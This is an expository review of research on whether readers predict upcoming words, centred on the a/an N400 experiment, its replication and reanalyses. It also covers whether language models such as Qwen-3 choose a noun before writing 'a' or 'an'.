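Researchers have not settled whether cloze probabilities should be converted to logarithms at all. Brothers and Kuperberg (2021), the latter of whom had co-written the surprisal reanalysis, compared the two scales in experiments on reading and picture naming and found that responses changed linearly with raw cloze probability. A conference abstract, *Is the relationship between word probability and processing difficulty linear or logarithmic?* (2021), suggests a way to reconcile this with the evidence for surprisal. If the brain already works with something like log probabilities, people may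 draw on them when they complete a sentence in a cloze test. The raw cloze values would then already be on the right scale, and taking their logarithm would transform them twice. In January 2026, *Clozing the Gap* was still exploring how best to smooth and transform cloze probabilities for predicting reading times.

Yan and colleagues had a reasonable argument for surprisal before they looked at the data, but their case would be much more convincing if someone had preregistered the same analysis and applied it to new readers. They concluded only that it was too early to say the replication contained no evidence of prediction at the article. This is close to the view of Nieuwland and colleagues, who also thought the effect might not be zero.

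### Every electrode and every time point

The original laboratory published its full answer three years later. Urbach, DeLong and colleagues (2020), in *An exploratory data analysis of word form prediction during word-by-word reading*, accepted that a correlation between ten averages can mislead, that the replication had used a better statistical model, and that any article effect is relatively small. But they objected to reducing each response to its average voltage at six electrodes between 200 and 500 milliseconds. That average could hide an effect that is shorter than this period or strongest at other electrodes.

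The reanalysis combined the 2005 recordings with two follow-up experiments that the laboratory had run by 2010. Altogether, 88 young adults read at two words per second and produced about 12,000 usable responses to articles. The follow-ups used new sentences to fill gaps in the range of cloze probabilities, and some presented two sentences at a time.

The researchers then fitted a statistical model separately at each of 26 electrodes and every 8 milliseconds, from a second and a half before the article to a second and a half after it. That makes 9,750 fits. At each one, they compared a model that included the article's cloze probability with a model that left it out, using the Akaike information criterion (AIC):

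AIC = 2K − 2 ln L

*L* is the probability of the data under the fitted model, and *K* is the number of estimated quantities in the model. Lower scores are better. Including cloze probability adds a 2-point penalty, so it is worth including only if the better fit lowers the score by more than 2 points. Urbach and colleagues looked for places where leaving it out raised the score by more than 4 points.

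For most of the period before the article, the two models did about equally well. From about 300 milliseconds after it, the model with cloze probability did better at electrodes on both sides of the back of the head. The difference peaked at around 400 milliseconds, and no similar difference appeared at the front. The slope was positive, meaning more expected articles produced a less negative voltage. The direction, timing and rough location match an N400 effect.

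A difference of 4 points is a lenient threshold. In a single comparison it corresponds to a p-value of about 0.014, so around 140 of 9,750 comparisons would pass by chance. These would tend to cluster, because voltages at neighbouring electrodes and moments are similar. The argument therefore depends on the cluster's position. The cluster begins after the article and appears where the N400 should be, whereas a chance cluster could have appeared anywhere in the three seconds.

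Several checks support the result. It held when the researchers removed the roughly 5% of responses with the greatest potential to distort the estimates. It also held whether or not the model allowed the effect to vary between readers. Differences between sentences in how often people continued them with something other than "a" or "an" could not account for the slope.

The replicators' model let the slope vary between sentences. Urbach and colleagues tried to do the same, but the fitting often failed, so their final models assume the same slope for every sentence. If the slopes differ, those models make the estimate look more precise than it is, and it might describe these 320 sentence beginnings well without holding for others.

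### The 2005 recordings on their own

Urbach and colleagues also analysed the three experiments separately. The second gave the clearest evidence, the third gave weaker evidence, and the first, published in 2005, gave no clear evidence. In that first experiment, AIC differences above 4 were scattered across the whole three seconds, with no obvious change when the article appeared. The slope did become slightly positive afterwards, but perhaps 100 to 200 milliseconds later than in the other experiments, and a strong 10-hertz rhythm in the recordings made the timing hard to judge.

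This is partly because the first experiment contributed only about 2,100 of the 12,000 responses. Still, the most cited evidence for the effect does not show it clearly when its own authors use a better method. According to Yan and colleagues, the laboratory had already reanalysed the 2005 recordings in 2012 and found the article effect between 254 and 357 milliseconds, strongest near the front of the head. The same recordings have therefore shown an effect towards the back of the head, an effect towards the front, or no clear effect, depending on the analysis.

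The 2020 paper has "exploratory" in its title because its authors had already analysed these recordings in other ways and knew the results. They thought it would be wrong to present another significance test as if they were coming to the data fresh, and they describe their evidence as "rough confirmation". They pooled three experiments because these most resembled the 2005 study and the replication. They left out an experiment with faster presentation and another with older adults, neither of which had shown the effect. This is sensible, but it means that the pooled estimate is not an average of everything the laboratory had found.

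The choice of 300 to 500 milliseconds seems to predate the 2020 paper. The evidence is Nieuwland's Retraction Watch article, *One team's struggle to publish a replication attempt, part 3*. It gives only his side of a bitter dispute with *Nature Neuroscience*, which had published the 2005 study and rejected the replication. He writes that during the 2017 review, DeLong and her colleagues submitted a reply that pooled the 2005 recordings with two older data sets and measured the voltage between 300 and 500 milliseconds. The effect was significant in the pooled data but not in the 2005 data alone. If his account is right, the team knew that this period gave a positive result by the time it published the later analysis, and perhaps before it began.

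### Comparing the slopes in microvolts

Nieuwland and colleagues report their slopes as the change in voltage when cloze probability goes from 0 to 100%, while Urbach and colleagues report the change for one standard deviation of cloze probability, which was 0.389 in their pooled data. Dividing Urbach's slopes by 0.389 converts them to Nieuwland's scale. For example, Urbach's slope at the electrode on the top of the head between 300 and 500 milliseconds was 0.22 µV, which becomes 0.57 µV.

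The table shows results with a 500-millisecond baseline. For the pooled experiments, it gives the lowest and highest slopes at three electrodes along the midline from the top of the head to the back. These ranges are not confidence intervals.

| Recordings | Period after the article | Electrodes | Slope from 0 to 100% cloze (µV) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Replication, 334 readers | 200–500 ms | Average of six, centre and back | 0.14 (95% interval −0.25 to 0.53) |
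| Three pooled experiments, 88 readers | 200–500 ms | Three on the midline | 0.36 to 0.49 |
| Three pooled experiments, 88 readers | 300–500 ms | Three on the midline | 0.57 to 0.75 |

Over the same period, the slopes from the pooled experiments fall inside the replication's interval. The two sets of recordings are therefore compatible, even though one paper reports not finding the effect and the other reports support for it. Both are also far from the original estimate of 1.25 µV. Between 200 and 500 milliseconds, the pooled slopes are 29% to 39% of that estimate.

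The larger slopes in the last row can't be compared directly with the replication, which did not report the period from 300 to 500 milliseconds. If the effect starts at 300 milliseconds, including the preceding 100 milliseconds would shrink the measured effect by about a third, which is roughly the difference between the second and third rows. But choosing a period because the effect looks strong there usually inflates the estimate, even when the effect is real. The six electrodes in the replication also extended further to the sides and less far back than the three in the table, so some of the remaining gap may come from electrode placement.

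### Pooling results from different laboratories

Combining several experiments that each give a small, uncertain estimate in the same direction can show more than any one of them alone. Nicenboim, Vasishth and Rösler (2020) did this in *Are words pre-activated probabilistically during sentence comprehension?*, after running a new experiment in German with 120 readers. Like the earlier Spanish and Dutch studies, the experiment used grammatical gender. It tested whether the N400 was larger when the word before a noun had a gender that readers did not expect.

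The experiment by Nicenboim and colleagues was inconclusive, although the result went in the expected direction. They then combined it with public data from recent replication attempts, including the nine-laboratory study, in a Bayesian random-effects meta-analysis. This method assumes that the true effect differs somewhat between experiments. It estimates both the average effect and how much the effects vary, giving more weight to more precise experiments. They found what they call a "relatively clear but very small effect".

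A simpler calculation shows how this can happen. The replication's article slope was 0.29 µV with a standard error of about 0.19. The native speakers in Ito and colleagues' two experiments gave 0.28 µV with a standard error of 0.23. Weighting each estimate by one over its squared standard error gives an average of 0.29 µV with a standard error of 0.15. The 95% interval runs from almost exactly zero to 0.57 µV, so the combined estimate is nearly significant even though neither estimate is close to significance alone.

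Pooling cannot remove a bias that the studies share. In the same example, both studies also found a positive slope *before* the article appeared. If differences between the sentences cause that slope, it will not average out across studies that use similar sentences. More data would only give a more precise estimate of the sum of the article effect and the spurious slope.

The meta-analysis by Nicenboim and colleagues is less exposed to this problem because it includes different languages and sentences. It also uses public data from recent replication attempts, which avoids some of the bias from publishing only successes. But the variety also limits the conclusion, because evidence from grammatical gender cannot show that people predict sounds. The pooled effect is good evidence that readers pre-activate something about a coming noun, but much weaker evidence for the a/an experiment's claim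 that they predict its sound.

Researchers have since looked for an article effect without EEG. In the maze task, readers build a sentence by choosing at each step between a word that continues it and one that doesn't fit. They respond more slowly when the correct word is an unexpected "a" or "an". This gives some support to the idea that readers predict upcoming words, but having to choose every word probably makes them think ahead more than they do in ordinary reading.

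### Why a small experiment that finds the effect will exaggerate it

If the true slope is around 0.3 µV, the first experiment's estimate was about four times too large. We should expect an overestimate like this when a small experiment looks for a small effect and gets a significant result.

Vasishth, Mertzen and colleagues (2018), in *The statistical significance filter leads to overoptimistic expectations of replicability*, explain why published effects from small experiments tend to be too large. A small experiment gives noisy estimates, which can land well above or well below the true value. An estimate is significant only if it is large compared with the noise, so if journals mainly publish significant results, the published estimates will mostly be the ones that chance has pushed upwards. Vasishth and colleagues showed this in practice by repeating a 2013 study of German reading times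 seven times, with 268 participants in total. The original estimates were so noisy that even non-significant results were fully compatible with them.

The replication's standard error makes it possible to estimate how strong this filter would have been for the a/an experiment. Standard errors shrink with the square root of the number of readers, so going from 334 readers back to 32 makes them larger:

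0.19 µV × √(334 / 32) ≈ 0.62 µV

With 32 readers, the standard error is 0.62 µV, so an estimate has to be at least 1.2 µV from zero (1.96 standard errors) to be significant. If the true slope is 0.3 µV, the experiment would reach significance about 8% of the time, and only with an estimate at least four times the true slope in size. Roughly one in ten of those significant estimates would have the wrong sign, and the rest would average about 1.5 µV.

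The original estimate of 1.25 µV is just above the threshold. This doesn't prove that DeLong and colleagues were misled in this way, because the threshold doesn't strictly apply to their significant result, which came from correlations between ten averages. But it does mean that the original and replication estimates could differ this much without a mistake in either experiment.

The calculation is rough because it attributes all the uncertainty to readers. Some of it comes from differences between sentences, and testing more people does not reduce that part. Both experiments used 80 sentences, so the true standard error for 32 readers is probably below 0.62 µV. If sentences account for half of the replication's squared standard error, the standard error for 32 readers would be about 0.45 µV and the threshold about 0.9 µV, which would still be a threefold exaggeration.

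By the same arithmetic, the standard error would have to fall to about 0.11 µV for an experiment to have an 80% chance of detecting a slope of 0.3 µV. If the standard error depended only on the number of readers, that would take more than 1,000 people. It would take even more with the original 80 sentences, so a new experiment would also need more sentences.

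## What an article effect, or its absence, would show

Even if that larger experiment found an undisputed slope of 0.3 µV, showing that readers had predicted the sound of "kite" would require four more things to be true. First, the voltage has to be a response to the article rather than to the words before it, which the slope before the article already puts in doubt. Second, it has to come from what readers expect rather than from the length or frequency of "an", which the balanced sentences rule out as causes. Third, the expectation has to be about the noun rather than just the article. Fourth, it has to include the noun's sound. There are reasonable alternatives to an expectation of the noun and its sound, which DeLong and colleagues treated as the obvious explanation.

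### Expecting "a" rather than "kite"

People have met the phrase "fly a kite" many times and may remember it whole. If the boy and the breeze bring the phrase to mind, "a" comes with it, and "an" is unexpected even if the reader never uses the first sound of "kite" to choose the article. A reader might also have learned only that "a" often follows "fly", and have no noun in mind. The 2005 analysis can't exclude either possibility, because it related the voltage to the cloze probability of the article itself, which can be high for any of these reasons.

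Fleur, Flecken and colleagues, in *Definitely saw it coming?*, used Dutch to separate the two kinds of expectation. The Dutch word for "the" is *de* before common-gender nouns and *het* before neuter nouns, but "a" is *een* before both. Their stories came in two versions. One led readers to expect "the church" (*de kerk*), as the place a religious family always goes on Sunday morning. The other led them to expect "a church" (*een kerk*), as what a religious mother on holiday always looks for straight away. Both versions then continued with either *de kerk* or *het gebedshuis*, "the house of worship".

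Readers who expect *een kerk* expect neither *de* nor *het*. If *het* still produces a larger N400 than *de*, the cause must be the noun they have in mind. If readers also predict the article, the difference should be larger in the version that leads them to expect *de*.

In the first experiment, with 48 readers, articles of the wrong gender made the voltage 0.55 µV more negative between 300 and 500 milliseconds, but the comparison between versions was inconclusive. The researchers searched those recordings for the place where the versions differed most, preregistered it, and tested 80 new readers. At the very back of the head, between 300 and 400 milliseconds, articles of the wrong gender changed the voltage by 0.78 µV when readers expected "the" but only 0.05 µV when they expected "a". Slightly further forward, between 500 and 700 milliseconds, they changed it in both versions (by 0.62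 and 0.50 µV).

Fleur and colleagues concluded that readers predict the article and also use it to revise their prediction of the noun. This is fairly good evidence, because they preregistered a pattern found by searching and then tested it on new people. One result fits less well. In the second experiment, but not the first, gender mattered near the front of the head only when readers had expected "a". It therefore seems safer to conclude that readers do both than to claim which part of the scalp shows which.

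The same method should work in English. An experimenter could lead readers to expect "the kite" and then show them "a" or "an". Both would be unexpected, so a difference in how readers respond to them would be much harder to explain by a stored phrase.

### A network that produces the effect without sounds

Even if the noun causes the effect, its sound may not be involved. Rabovsky (2020) showed this in *Change in a probabilistic representation of meaning can account for N400 effects*, using a small neural network called the Sentence Gestalt model.

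The network receives a sentence one word at a time. Each word has its own input unit, which doesn't encode letters or sounds, so nothing in the input for "pine" indicates that it starts with a consonant. The network uses each word to update the state of a hidden layer, which represents the event the sentence describes. During training, a program probes the network after every word for the actor, the action, and the thing acted on. The network outputs features of meaning, such as "can grow", and the program adjusts the network's connections to reduce the errors.

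Because these questions include the object before the object has appeared, the network does best by activating the features of each possible object according to how likely it is. After "The man waters", pines are likely and oaks less so. The network's version of the N400 is the amount by which the next word changes the hidden layer:

simulated N400 = Σ | activation of unit *i* after the word − activation of unit *i* before it |

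The sum is over all the units in the layer. The more a word changes about the expected event, the larger the N400 it produces. This is close to the Bayesian surprise that Yan and colleagues proposed, but applied to features of meaning instead of nouns.

Rabovsky trained ten copies of the network on 800,000 artificial sentences each. Each of ten actions had a likely object (70%) and a less likely one (30%), and the two always took different articles, as in "waters a pine" and "waters an oak". The articles had no features of meaning. In the first simulation the noun always came directly after the article, so "an" always meant that the man was watering an oak. The less likely article changed the hidden layer more than the likely one did, with a difference of 1.87 standard deviations, compared with 2.71 for nouns in the group's earlier simulations.

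A network with no representation of sound had therefore produced an article effect, because it had learned which meanings tend to follow "an". Rabovsky argues that an N400 at the article can't show that readers predict sounds, though she doesn't rule out that they do.

It's less clear that people could learn the rule this way. The network was trained repeatedly on only a handful of objects, so it could learn each pairing separately. English speakers know thousands of nouns and can choose the right article for one they first heard a minute ago, which they can only do from its sound. But "kite" and "airplane" are familiar words, and readers may have learned to link "an" with the meanings of familiar words. One way to find out would be to teach readers new nouns before testing them.

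If Rabovsky's explanation is right, an article effect would still be evidence of prediction, since the reader must expect some object before "an" can change that expectation. The effect would support the claim that readers pre-activate a word's meaning, but not the claim that they pre-activate its sound.

### Why "an old kite" matters

Nieuwland and colleagues suggest two ways in which readers could predict "kite" and still show no article effect. Readers might expect the word soon, but not necessarily next. Predictions about its exact position would often fail, because a noun directly follows "a" or "an" only about 33% of the time in two large collections of British and American English. Or readers might expect "kite" next and, when they read "an", conclude only that another word will come first. In both cases, they still expect the boy to be flying a kite.

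Rabovsky's second simulation reproduces this situation. She added an adjective after each article, roughly "an old" and "a new", and let either adjective precede either tree. The network still predicted a pine after "waters" as strongly as before, but "an" was no longer evidence against a pine, so the article effect vanished.

English falls between the two simulations. A simplified calculation, using the probabilities of the two trees in place of the hidden layer, shows roughly where. Before the article, the pine has a probability of 0.7 and the oak 0.3. If "an" always means an oak and "a" always means a pine, then "an" moves the pine to 0 and the oak to 1, a total change of 1.4, while "a" moves the pine to 1 and the oak to 0, a total change of 0.6. Now suppose that a noun directly follows the article one time in three, and that otherwise an adjective comes first and is equally likely to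 begin with a vowel or a consonant sound.

| Noun directly follows the article | Change at "a" | Change at "an" | Difference |
|---|---|---|---|
| Always | 0.60 | 1.40 | 0.80 |
| One time in three | 0.25 | 0.32 | 0.08 |
| Never | 0 | 0 | 0 |

The difference between the articles falls by about 90%, even though the reader expects the pine just as strongly in every row. The figure depends on the adjectives. If only a fifth of them start with a vowel sound, and half the sentences favour each article, the average difference is about a sixth of its full size instead of a tenth. Rabovsky's model makes no predictions in microvolts, so we can't compare these figures directly with the replication's 0.29 µV. But on this account we would expect a tiny article effect and a large noun effect.

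In the experiment, a noun followed the article every time, so over 80 sentences readers could have learned to trust "a" and "an" more than they do in ordinary English. There is some evidence that readers don't adjust so quickly. In *Lexical prediction does not rationally adapt to prediction error*, Van Wonderen and Nieuwland (2023) tested 200 Dutch readers on stories that ended predictably either 75% or 25% of the time. Articles of the wrong gender produced an effect in both conditions, with little sign that it depended on how often predictions came true. The comparison is loose, because the study varied the success of predictions and not the reliability of the article. Still, it suggests that readers' long experience of adjectives following articles, as in "an old" or "a new", could outweigh what they learn during one experiment.

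If readers predict the phrase "a kite" as a unit, "an" contradicts that prediction whatever comes next, so the possibility of an adjective before "kite" can't explain the missing effect. Nieuwland and colleagues call their results incompatible with phrase prediction. That slightly overstates the case, because their interval reaches 0.67 µV, but the null result is stronger evidence against predicted phrases than against predicted nouns.

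### Articles that rule out the noun

Grammatical gender avoids the problem of position. A Spanish reader who expects a feminine noun and sees the masculine article *el* has to give up that noun, however many adjectives come between them. If the a/an effect is so small because of low reliability, gender effects should be larger, as Rabovsky's model predicts.

Languages differ in how firmly an article rules out a noun. Spanish has a separate article for each combination of gender, number and definiteness. Dutch *de* also precedes plurals, and *het* also precedes diminutives, so a reader who expects *de kerk* and sees *het* could still expect *het kerkje*, "the little church". Similarly, the German feminine article *die* is also the plural article.

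The Spanish results are the most encouraging, though they vary. As Fleur and colleagues recount, Nicole Wicha and her colleagues found a larger N400 at articles of the wrong gender in two studies published in 2003, which replaced the noun with a drawing. When they used written nouns in 2004, they found a P600 instead. Later Spanish studies mostly report something like an N400. In *Prediction is Production*, Martin, Branzi and Bar (2018) call the response they recorded an N400 but add that whether it is a true N400 is "open to debate".

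The early Dutch results varied much more. The studies mostly used adjectives, which also change with gender. "Big" is *grote* before a common-gender noun and *groot* before a neuter one. In 2005, Jos van Berkum and colleagues reported that the wrong ending made the voltage more positive between 50 and 250 milliseconds. *Great expectations* (Otten, Nieuwland and Van Berkum, 2007) reported a more negative voltage at the front right of the head between 300 and 600 milliseconds. A 2008 study found a negative shift between 900 and 1,200 milliseconds. Researchers counted all of these as signs of prediction. If an effect can go in either direction, at any time and anywhere on the scalp, one will appear by chance quite often.

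Nieuwland, Arkhipova and Rodríguez-Gómez (2020), in *Anticipating words during spoken discourse comprehension*, repeated the 2005 experiment with 187 listeners and twice as many stories. Instead of the early positive shift, they found a small negative one, which their Bayes factors did not support. The effects at the nouns did replicate. The outcome is much like that of the a/an replication, but here adjectives cannot weaken the cue.

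Studies of Dutch articles have produced better evidence of prediction, though the early evidence was weak. A 2009 study reported an effect, but Arnold Kochari and Monique Flecken found no significant effect when they reused its materials. Their Bayesian analysis supported neither an effect nor its absence. Fleur and colleagues, including Flecken, noticed that in both studies the voltages began to separate at the moment the article appeared, before the brain could have responded to it. They suspect slow drift, the same kind of problem as the slope before the article in the a/an data. They also point out that many of the sentences led readers to expect "a", so *de* and *het* were both surprising for reasons unrelated to gender.

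That leaves the two experiments by Fleur and colleagues and Van Wonderen and Nieuwland's study of 200 readers as the best evidence that readers use an article to revise their prediction of a noun. When readers expected "the", the effects in Fleur's two experiments were 0.74 and 0.54 µV between 300 and 500 milliseconds, for articles whose average cloze probability differed by more than 90 percentage points. Both are larger than the replication's 0.29 µV for "a" and "an", as expected if reliability matters. However, the uncertainties overlap, and the Dutch contexts made the noun extremely predictable, with an average cloze probability of 92%. Nicenboim and colleagues found no clear evidence for or against larger effects from gender. Rabovsky notes that their meta-analysis didn't include the early Spanish studies, and that detecting such a difference would take a very large sample.

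Haeuser and Borovsky (2025), in *Got it right up front?*, asked one group of people for two different endings to each German sentence, then timed 79 others reading the sentences word by word. Readers moved past the article faster when one ending was much more popular than the other, whether or not the article fitted that ending. Haeuser and Borovsky conclude that readers hold several predictions at once and weigh them by likelihood. That may be right, but a speed-up that doesn't depend on which article appears is better evidence about the reader's state before the article than about a clash between the article and the expected ending. In an earlier experiment they ran with 84 young adults, the article's own predictability had no measurable effect on reading times.

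### A failed test and a refuted hypothesis

"An" produces a larger N400 only if the reader expects "kite" right after the article and every step from that expectation to the change in voltage succeeds. If the effect is missing, at least one of these conditions is false, but we can't tell which from the recording. An experiment tests a hypothesis only in combination with other assumptions, which philosophers of science call the Duhem–Quine problem.

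After the replication, it is very hard to maintain that all of these conditions regularly hold strongly enough to produce the original effect. Nieuwland and colleagues conclude that the claim that people routinely predict the sounds of upcoming words has lost its main support. They add that their results are not evidence against prediction in general and don't necessarily rule out the prediction of sounds.

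This explanation may be too generous. "An old kite" was just as possible in 2005, when few people treated it as a reason to doubt a positive result. If readers don't predict exact positions, the original experiment should not have worked either, and its success needs another explanation. An assumption added to explain a failure should lead to new predictions that could also fail. One such prediction is that gender should produce larger effects, and the evidence so far only slightly favours it.

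Husband (2022), in *Prediction in the maze*, tested the replication's sentences with the maze task, which makes readers commit to each next word. The 36 readers in the final analysis took about 46 milliseconds longer over an unexpected article and 362 milliseconds longer over an unexpected noun. The article effect was larger in people who responded slowly. Excluding the five slowest at the article reduced it to 19 milliseconds, though it remained significant. If anticipating "a" or "an" takes extra time, people may seldom do it in ordinary reading.

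Researchers can also look for sound prediction at the expected word itself, where an intervening adjective makes no difference. In *Do 'early' brain responses reveal word form prediction during language comprehension?*, Nieuwland reviewed studies of brain responses that come before the N400 and found the evidence weak and inconsistent. In *Can You Hear What's Coming?*, Poulton and Nieuwland (2022) tried to replicate one of these responses, an early negative shift when a spoken word begins with an unexpected sound. They failed to replicate it with 48 listeners, more than twice as many as in earlier studies. This failure is stronger evidence against routine sound prediction than another null result at "an" would be, because it can't be explained by people still expecting "kite" after an adjective, as in "an old kite".

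## Evidence from outputs: whether a correct "an" shows that the noun was chosen

A language model can predict "an" correctly without choosing a noun, so writing "an accountant" doesn't show that it chose "accountant" before it wrote the article.

Rofin, Naghiyev and Hahn (2026), in *Understanding the Emergence of Seemingly Useless Features in Next-Token Predictors*, describe what next-token training rewards: learning how probable each possible next token is. For an article, the a/an rule determines what that probability should be. Suppose that "a" or "an" is certain to come next and that writers always follow the rule. "An" then appears exactly when the word after it begins with a vowel sound, so its probability is a sum:

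P(an | context) = Σ P(*w* comes after the article | context)

The sum is over every word *w* that begins with a vowel sound, including adjectives such as "experienced".

Suppose, using invented numbers, that the next noun after "Someone who handles financial records is" will be "accountant" with probability 0.70, "bookkeeper" with 0.25 and "clerk" with 0.05. If the noun directly follows the article, "an" should get 0.70 and "a" should get 0.25 + 0.05 = 0.30.

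### Three ways to reach 0.70

A model could reach 0.70 by representing all three nouns, each in proportion to its probability, and adding the probabilities of those that take "an". It would then have information about the coming noun without having chosen one.

Training penalises surprisal, and settling on a noun early would increase it. Suppose the article is "an" 70% of the time. A model that gives "an" a probability of 0.70 has an average surprisal of 0.88 bits at the article. A model that has settled on "accountant" and gives "an" a probability of 0.99 has almost no surprisal when the article is "an" but 6.6 bits when it is "a", for an average of 2.0 bits. Training therefore favours keeping several nouns open when the noun is uncertain.

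The model could also reach 0.70 without representing any nouns. If sentences about people who handle financial records often continue with "an", it could learn that association directly, much as a reader might remember that "a" follows "fly".

A third possibility is that the model represents a general property of the coming word, such as "probably takes *an*", but not which word it is. Models of all three kinds would write "a" and "an" at the same rates.

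In the first case, the noun may be undecided until the program picks the article. If the program picks tokens at random according to their probabilities, it writes "an" in 70% of runs, after which "accountant" is the only noun left. In the other 30% it writes "a", and the probability of "bookkeeper" rises from 0.25 to 0.83. The model's hidden states before the article are identical in every run, so they can't contain a different choice of noun each time.

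*From Deceptive Outputs to Deceptive Mechanisms* (2026) makes the same point with a guessing game. A user asks a model to think of a number, asks several questions about it, then asks what the number was. If the model answers "7", this doesn't establish that it had chosen 7 before the final question, because it could have picked the number while answering.

Even when the most probable token is always picked, a correct "an" doesn't show that the model had already chosen a noun. Suppose the probabilities were 0.40 for "bookkeeper", 0.35 for "accountant" and 0.25 for "auditor". A model that added up the probabilities of the nouns that take each article would give "an" 0.60, so it would write "an" and then "accountant". A model that first chose the most probable noun would write "a bookkeeper". Sentences like this could distinguish the two methods, but when a sentence points strongly to one noun,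 both methods give the same article.

Researchers can learn a little more from outputs by looking at probabilities before the answer appears. *When Does a Language Model Commit?* (2026) scores a fixed set of possible answers while a Qwen3 model is writing the words before its answer. In one set of 96 tests, the model's preference stabilised an average of 17 positions before the answer began, and always on the answer it eventually gave. This is good evidence of an early preference, but the model in the first example also prefers "accountant" before it writes the article, and it still produces "a bookkeeper" or "a clerk" in 30% of runs.

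None of this makes lookahead unlikely. Representing "accountant" at the word "is" would help a model predict the next token, "an", so ordinary training rewards it directly. Rofin and colleagues describe another possible cause, which they call circuit sharing. A model uses the same parameters at every position, so a computation learned for predicting "accountant" after "an" may also run one position earlier. *Do language models plan ahead for future tokens?* (2024) found that small models such as GPT-2 mostly compute what helps predict the next token, and that some of this is also useful later. A representation of the noun at "is" could arise this way, without any special mechanism for planning.

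### How often Qwen-3 models choose "an"

Hanna and Ameisen tested whether models choose the right article. They used Alibaba's Qwen-3 models in six sizes, from 0.6 billion to 32 billion parameters (the numbers that training adjusts). Each test sentence described something and stopped just before the article, and they recorded the model's next token.

When given only the description, the models often continued with something other than an article, so the researchers put a randomly chosen, completed example before each test sentence. A full prompt might describe what a therapist does, name the profession, and then continue with "Someone who heals sick pets is". The example also shows a noun directly after the article, which should make answers like "an experienced vet" less common.

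The dataset covers 108 professions and 350 concrete nouns. Claude 4 Sonnet, a model from Anthropic, wrote the descriptions, and the researchers removed or rewrote any that were too vague.

| Items | Take "a" | Take "an" | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Professions | 86 | 22 | 108 |
| Concrete nouns | 267 | 83 | 350 |
| Both | 353 | 105 | 458 |

A model that always wrote "a" would be right on 353 of the 458 items, or 77%, without using the descriptions. Overall accuracy would also hide real improvement. A model that got 95% of the "a" items and 30% of the "an" items right would score 80% overall, just three points higher than the model that always wrote "a".

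Hanna and Ameisen therefore report recall, which is the share of items of one kind that the model gets right, separately for "a" and "an". Every model had a recall above 0.8 for "a". For "an", the two smallest models, with 0.6 and 1.7 billion parameters, scored zero because they always wrote "a". Recall of "an" then rose steadily through the models with 4 and 8 billion parameters, and passed 0.8 at 14 billion. (With only 105 "an" items, these figures have some sampling error.)

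Another solution is to start with equal numbers of nouns that take "an" and nouns that take "a". In *What's the plan?*, Maar, Paperno and colleagues (2026) did this by writing questions for 20 pairs of nouns, such as "eye" and "heart".

High recall of both articles is fairly strong evidence that the largest models use the description to choose the article. Low recall is harder to interpret, because recall counts only the most probable token. Suppose a small model gives "an" a probability of 0.05 when the answer is "therapist" and 0.40 when it is "accountant", with "a" getting the rest. It would write "a" both times and have zero recall of "an", even though the odds of "an" are almost 13 times higher for "accountant". The human experiments looked for graded effects like this, so comparing the probabilities of "an" across sentences would match them more closely than recall does.

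The ability doesn't seem to come from the later training that turns a model into an assistant. The base versions of Qwen-3, which have not had that training, had slightly better recall of "an" than the assistant versions at 1.7 billion parameters and above. Hanna and Ameisen suggest this is because the a/an sentences resemble the text that models first learn from.

The scarcity of "an" may not fully explain the failures. In a Spanish version of the task, 223 nouns took *el* and 188 took *la*, a nearly even split, yet recall of *la* never exceeded 0.6. The researchers think Qwen-3 may be weak in Spanish. If so, the results are little help in judging whether gender is a better test than sound for models, as it seems to be for human readers.

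### Forcing the wrong article

A model might also write "a" because it can't infer that the answer is "accountant". To check this, Hanna and Ameisen supplied the article and looked at which noun followed. Given the correct article, models with more than 4 billion parameters produced the intended noun over 80% of the time, and smaller models did moderately well.

This suggests that the smaller models could often identify the noun but failed to use it when choosing the article. However, the correct article also makes the noun easier to predict. In the invented example, supplying "an" raises the probability of "accountant" from 0.70 to 1. A model can therefore produce the intended noun after "an" even if the noun's probability was well below 1 before.

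The researchers also supplied the wrong article, which gives the model a misleading hint. After "Someone who handles financial records is a", the intended noun would make the ungrammatical phrase "a accountant". Even the best-scoring models produced the intended noun in only 30 to 40% of cases, but this is far more than chance because a model could write almost any word there. Hanna and Ameisen conclude that models sometimes plan for a word so strongly that they write it even after the wrong article.

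That may be true, but the description is still in the context after the wrong article, so the model can work out "accountant" at that point, whether or not it had represented the noun earlier. It might then write "a accountant" because it applies the a/an rule weakly.

A second task supports this alternative. The model reads a simple subtraction, such as "There were 5 dogs but 4 left. Now there", and has to continue with "is 1". Small Qwen-3 models mostly failed to choose "is", but gave the right number almost every time even after the wrong verb, producing phrases like "there are 1 dog". The models with 14 and 32 billion parameters chose the verb correctly, but gave the right number far less often after the wrong verb. When the researchers supplied "is", these models tended to write "1" whatever the correct number was.

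The models that were worst at choosing the verb were therefore the most likely to keep the right number after a wrong verb. If persistence measured planning, the opposite should have happened. Persistence probably depends at least as much on how strictly a model makes its words agree as on planning.

A change of noun would not show that the model had no earlier expectation either. A model that expected "accountant" and then received "a" could follow the a/an rule and write "bookkeeper". It could also write "a certified accountant", which, like "an old kite", keeps the expected noun but puts an adjective before it, so a test that checks only the next word would miss it.

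The wrong-article test resembles the human experiment because the researcher chooses an article that doesn't fit the expected noun. But in the human experiment, the noun always agreed with the article, so readers saw "an airplane" and never "an kite" (except in the separate control experiment). Another difference is that the researchers measured the response to the article itself, whereas the wrong-article test looks at the word after it. The equivalent measure for a model would be the surprisal of the unexpected article.

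A closer human comparison is the cloze test that Nieuwland and colleagues used to prepare their materials. They cut each sentence off after either the expected or the unexpected article, and 30 people completed each version. Someone given "the boy went outside to fly an" could write "airplane" or "old kite", and the second answer would show that the person kept "kite" despite the unexpected article. The responses are public, so researchers could count answers like "old kite" and compare them with a model's continuations of the same sentences.

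### What the choice of article leaves open

Outputs can show that information about the coming word affects the article. The most convincing demonstration uses words that the model has never seen, because it can't have learned which article goes with them.

In *How Do Language Models Represent and Use Phonological Information for Allomorph Selection?*, Kim and Lee (2026) created 500 such words for each of three models with between 1 and 3 billion parameters. A model represents each token in its vocabulary by a list of numbers called an embedding. Kim and Lee made the invented words by creating new embeddings that statistically resembled those of real words. They placed each invented word in a Chinese sentence meaning "I saw a ..." and asked the model to translate the sentence into English. The Chinese sentence gives no clue to whether the English article should be "a" or "an".

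They changed only how far each invented word's embedding lay along a direction that separates real words that take "an" from real words that take "a". At one end almost all the invented words got "a", and at the other end most got "an". The preference for "a" was stronger, which fits both its greater frequency in English and the Qwen-3 results.

The sentence stayed the same, so a memorised link between it and the article can't explain this. The models must have used a property of a word they had not yet written in English. But the Chinese sentence had already supplied the word, so the experiment doesn't show that a model chooses its own noun in advance. A model that completes the sentence about financial records might still rely on a memorised link.

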